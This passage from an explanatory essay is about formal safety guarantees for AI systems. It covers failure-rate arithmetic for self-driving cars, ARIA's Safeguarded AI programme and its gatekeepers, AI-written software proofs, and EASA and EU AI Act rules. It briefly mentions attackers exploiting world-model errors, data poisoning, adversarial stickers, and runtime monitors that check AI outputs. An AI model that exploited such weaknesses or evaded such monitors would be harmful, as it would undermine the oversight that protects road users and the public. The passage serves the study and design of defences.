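(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a car makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, the probability of an hour without failure is 96.5 per cent. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the usual aviation limit for catastrophic failures, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is far too small to confirm by testing alone. An attacker would also look for situations in which the world model is wrong, so an ε measured in normal traffic would be too low.

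Another reply is to allow for every behaviour in a broad set instead of predicting what people will do. This makes the guarantee more credible but the system less useful. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, the braking rule permits at most 23 km/h when the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, and the car would have to slow almost to a stop whenever it passed someone on the pavement.

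Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. This does not quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover every route to disaster, while a plan needs only one route that works. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though they could still be false.

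### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple originally directed the programme, which began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in industry, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

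In November 2025 the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Instead of training specialised AI systems, it would build better mathematical tools for general ones to use. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis by current director Nora Ammann, explains that £18 million moved from training to tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead, although existing projects will finish.

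The programme has therefore moved towards software, where specifications are easier to write. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review very carefully.

### Cheap proofs for ordinary software

Proving properties of conventional programs already takes much less work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The best-known one, for the core of the seL4 operating system, took 20 person-years.

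The libraries already had fuzz tests, programs that feed them large numbers of unusual inputs to try to crash them. The researchers turned each test into a specification that the test program must not make a memory error on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives details of the method.

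Nobody has to read those 180 million lines or trust the model that wrote them, because a proof checker, which is a small program, accepts only valid steps. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

A valid proof can establish the wrong property. For example, a library that decodes photographs could be proved free of memory errors and still return the wrong picture. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficulty has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications and models.

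This makes the conventional parts of a car or an agent much easier to secure. AI could help prove that the braking monitor's code implements the formula, or that CaMeL's interpreter never passes untrusted data to the planning model. It could not help prove that a network recognises stop signs, because that claim still lacks an exact specification.

### What authorities accept

Regulators do not currently require a proof that a network is secure. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team, leaving more autonomous systems for later. The guidance covers only networks whose weights stay fixed after approval. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, document the data and the training, and test performance under those conditions. EASA accepts that people may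 not be able to understand the network well enough. For the remaining risk, it suggests, among other measures, runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the network's output and a conventional system serves as a backup. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications based on this work.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained models and adversarial inputs. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but it doesn't specify how large a change to an input a system must withstand or how often it may fail.

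The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Aircraft and cars fall under their own safety laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The list excludes systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, so many passport gates may not count as high-risk on that ground.

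Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable at an "appropriate" level. In 2020 Berghoff and colleagues suggested that an AI system might have to pass a special test, much as people take a driving test, which enforces a minimum standard but does not guarantee safe driving. The comparison is weaker under attack, because thousands of cars with the same weights may all misread the same sticker, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. NIST's advice to keep monitoring and updating a system addresses this only after someone has noticed the attack.

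Berghoff and colleagues also raised the option of banning systems from particularly safety-critical uses if they cannot meet the accepted level of risk. They were thinking mainly of "pure AI systems", so a manufacturer might still be able to use the same network with a monitor that keeps the risk within the limit.
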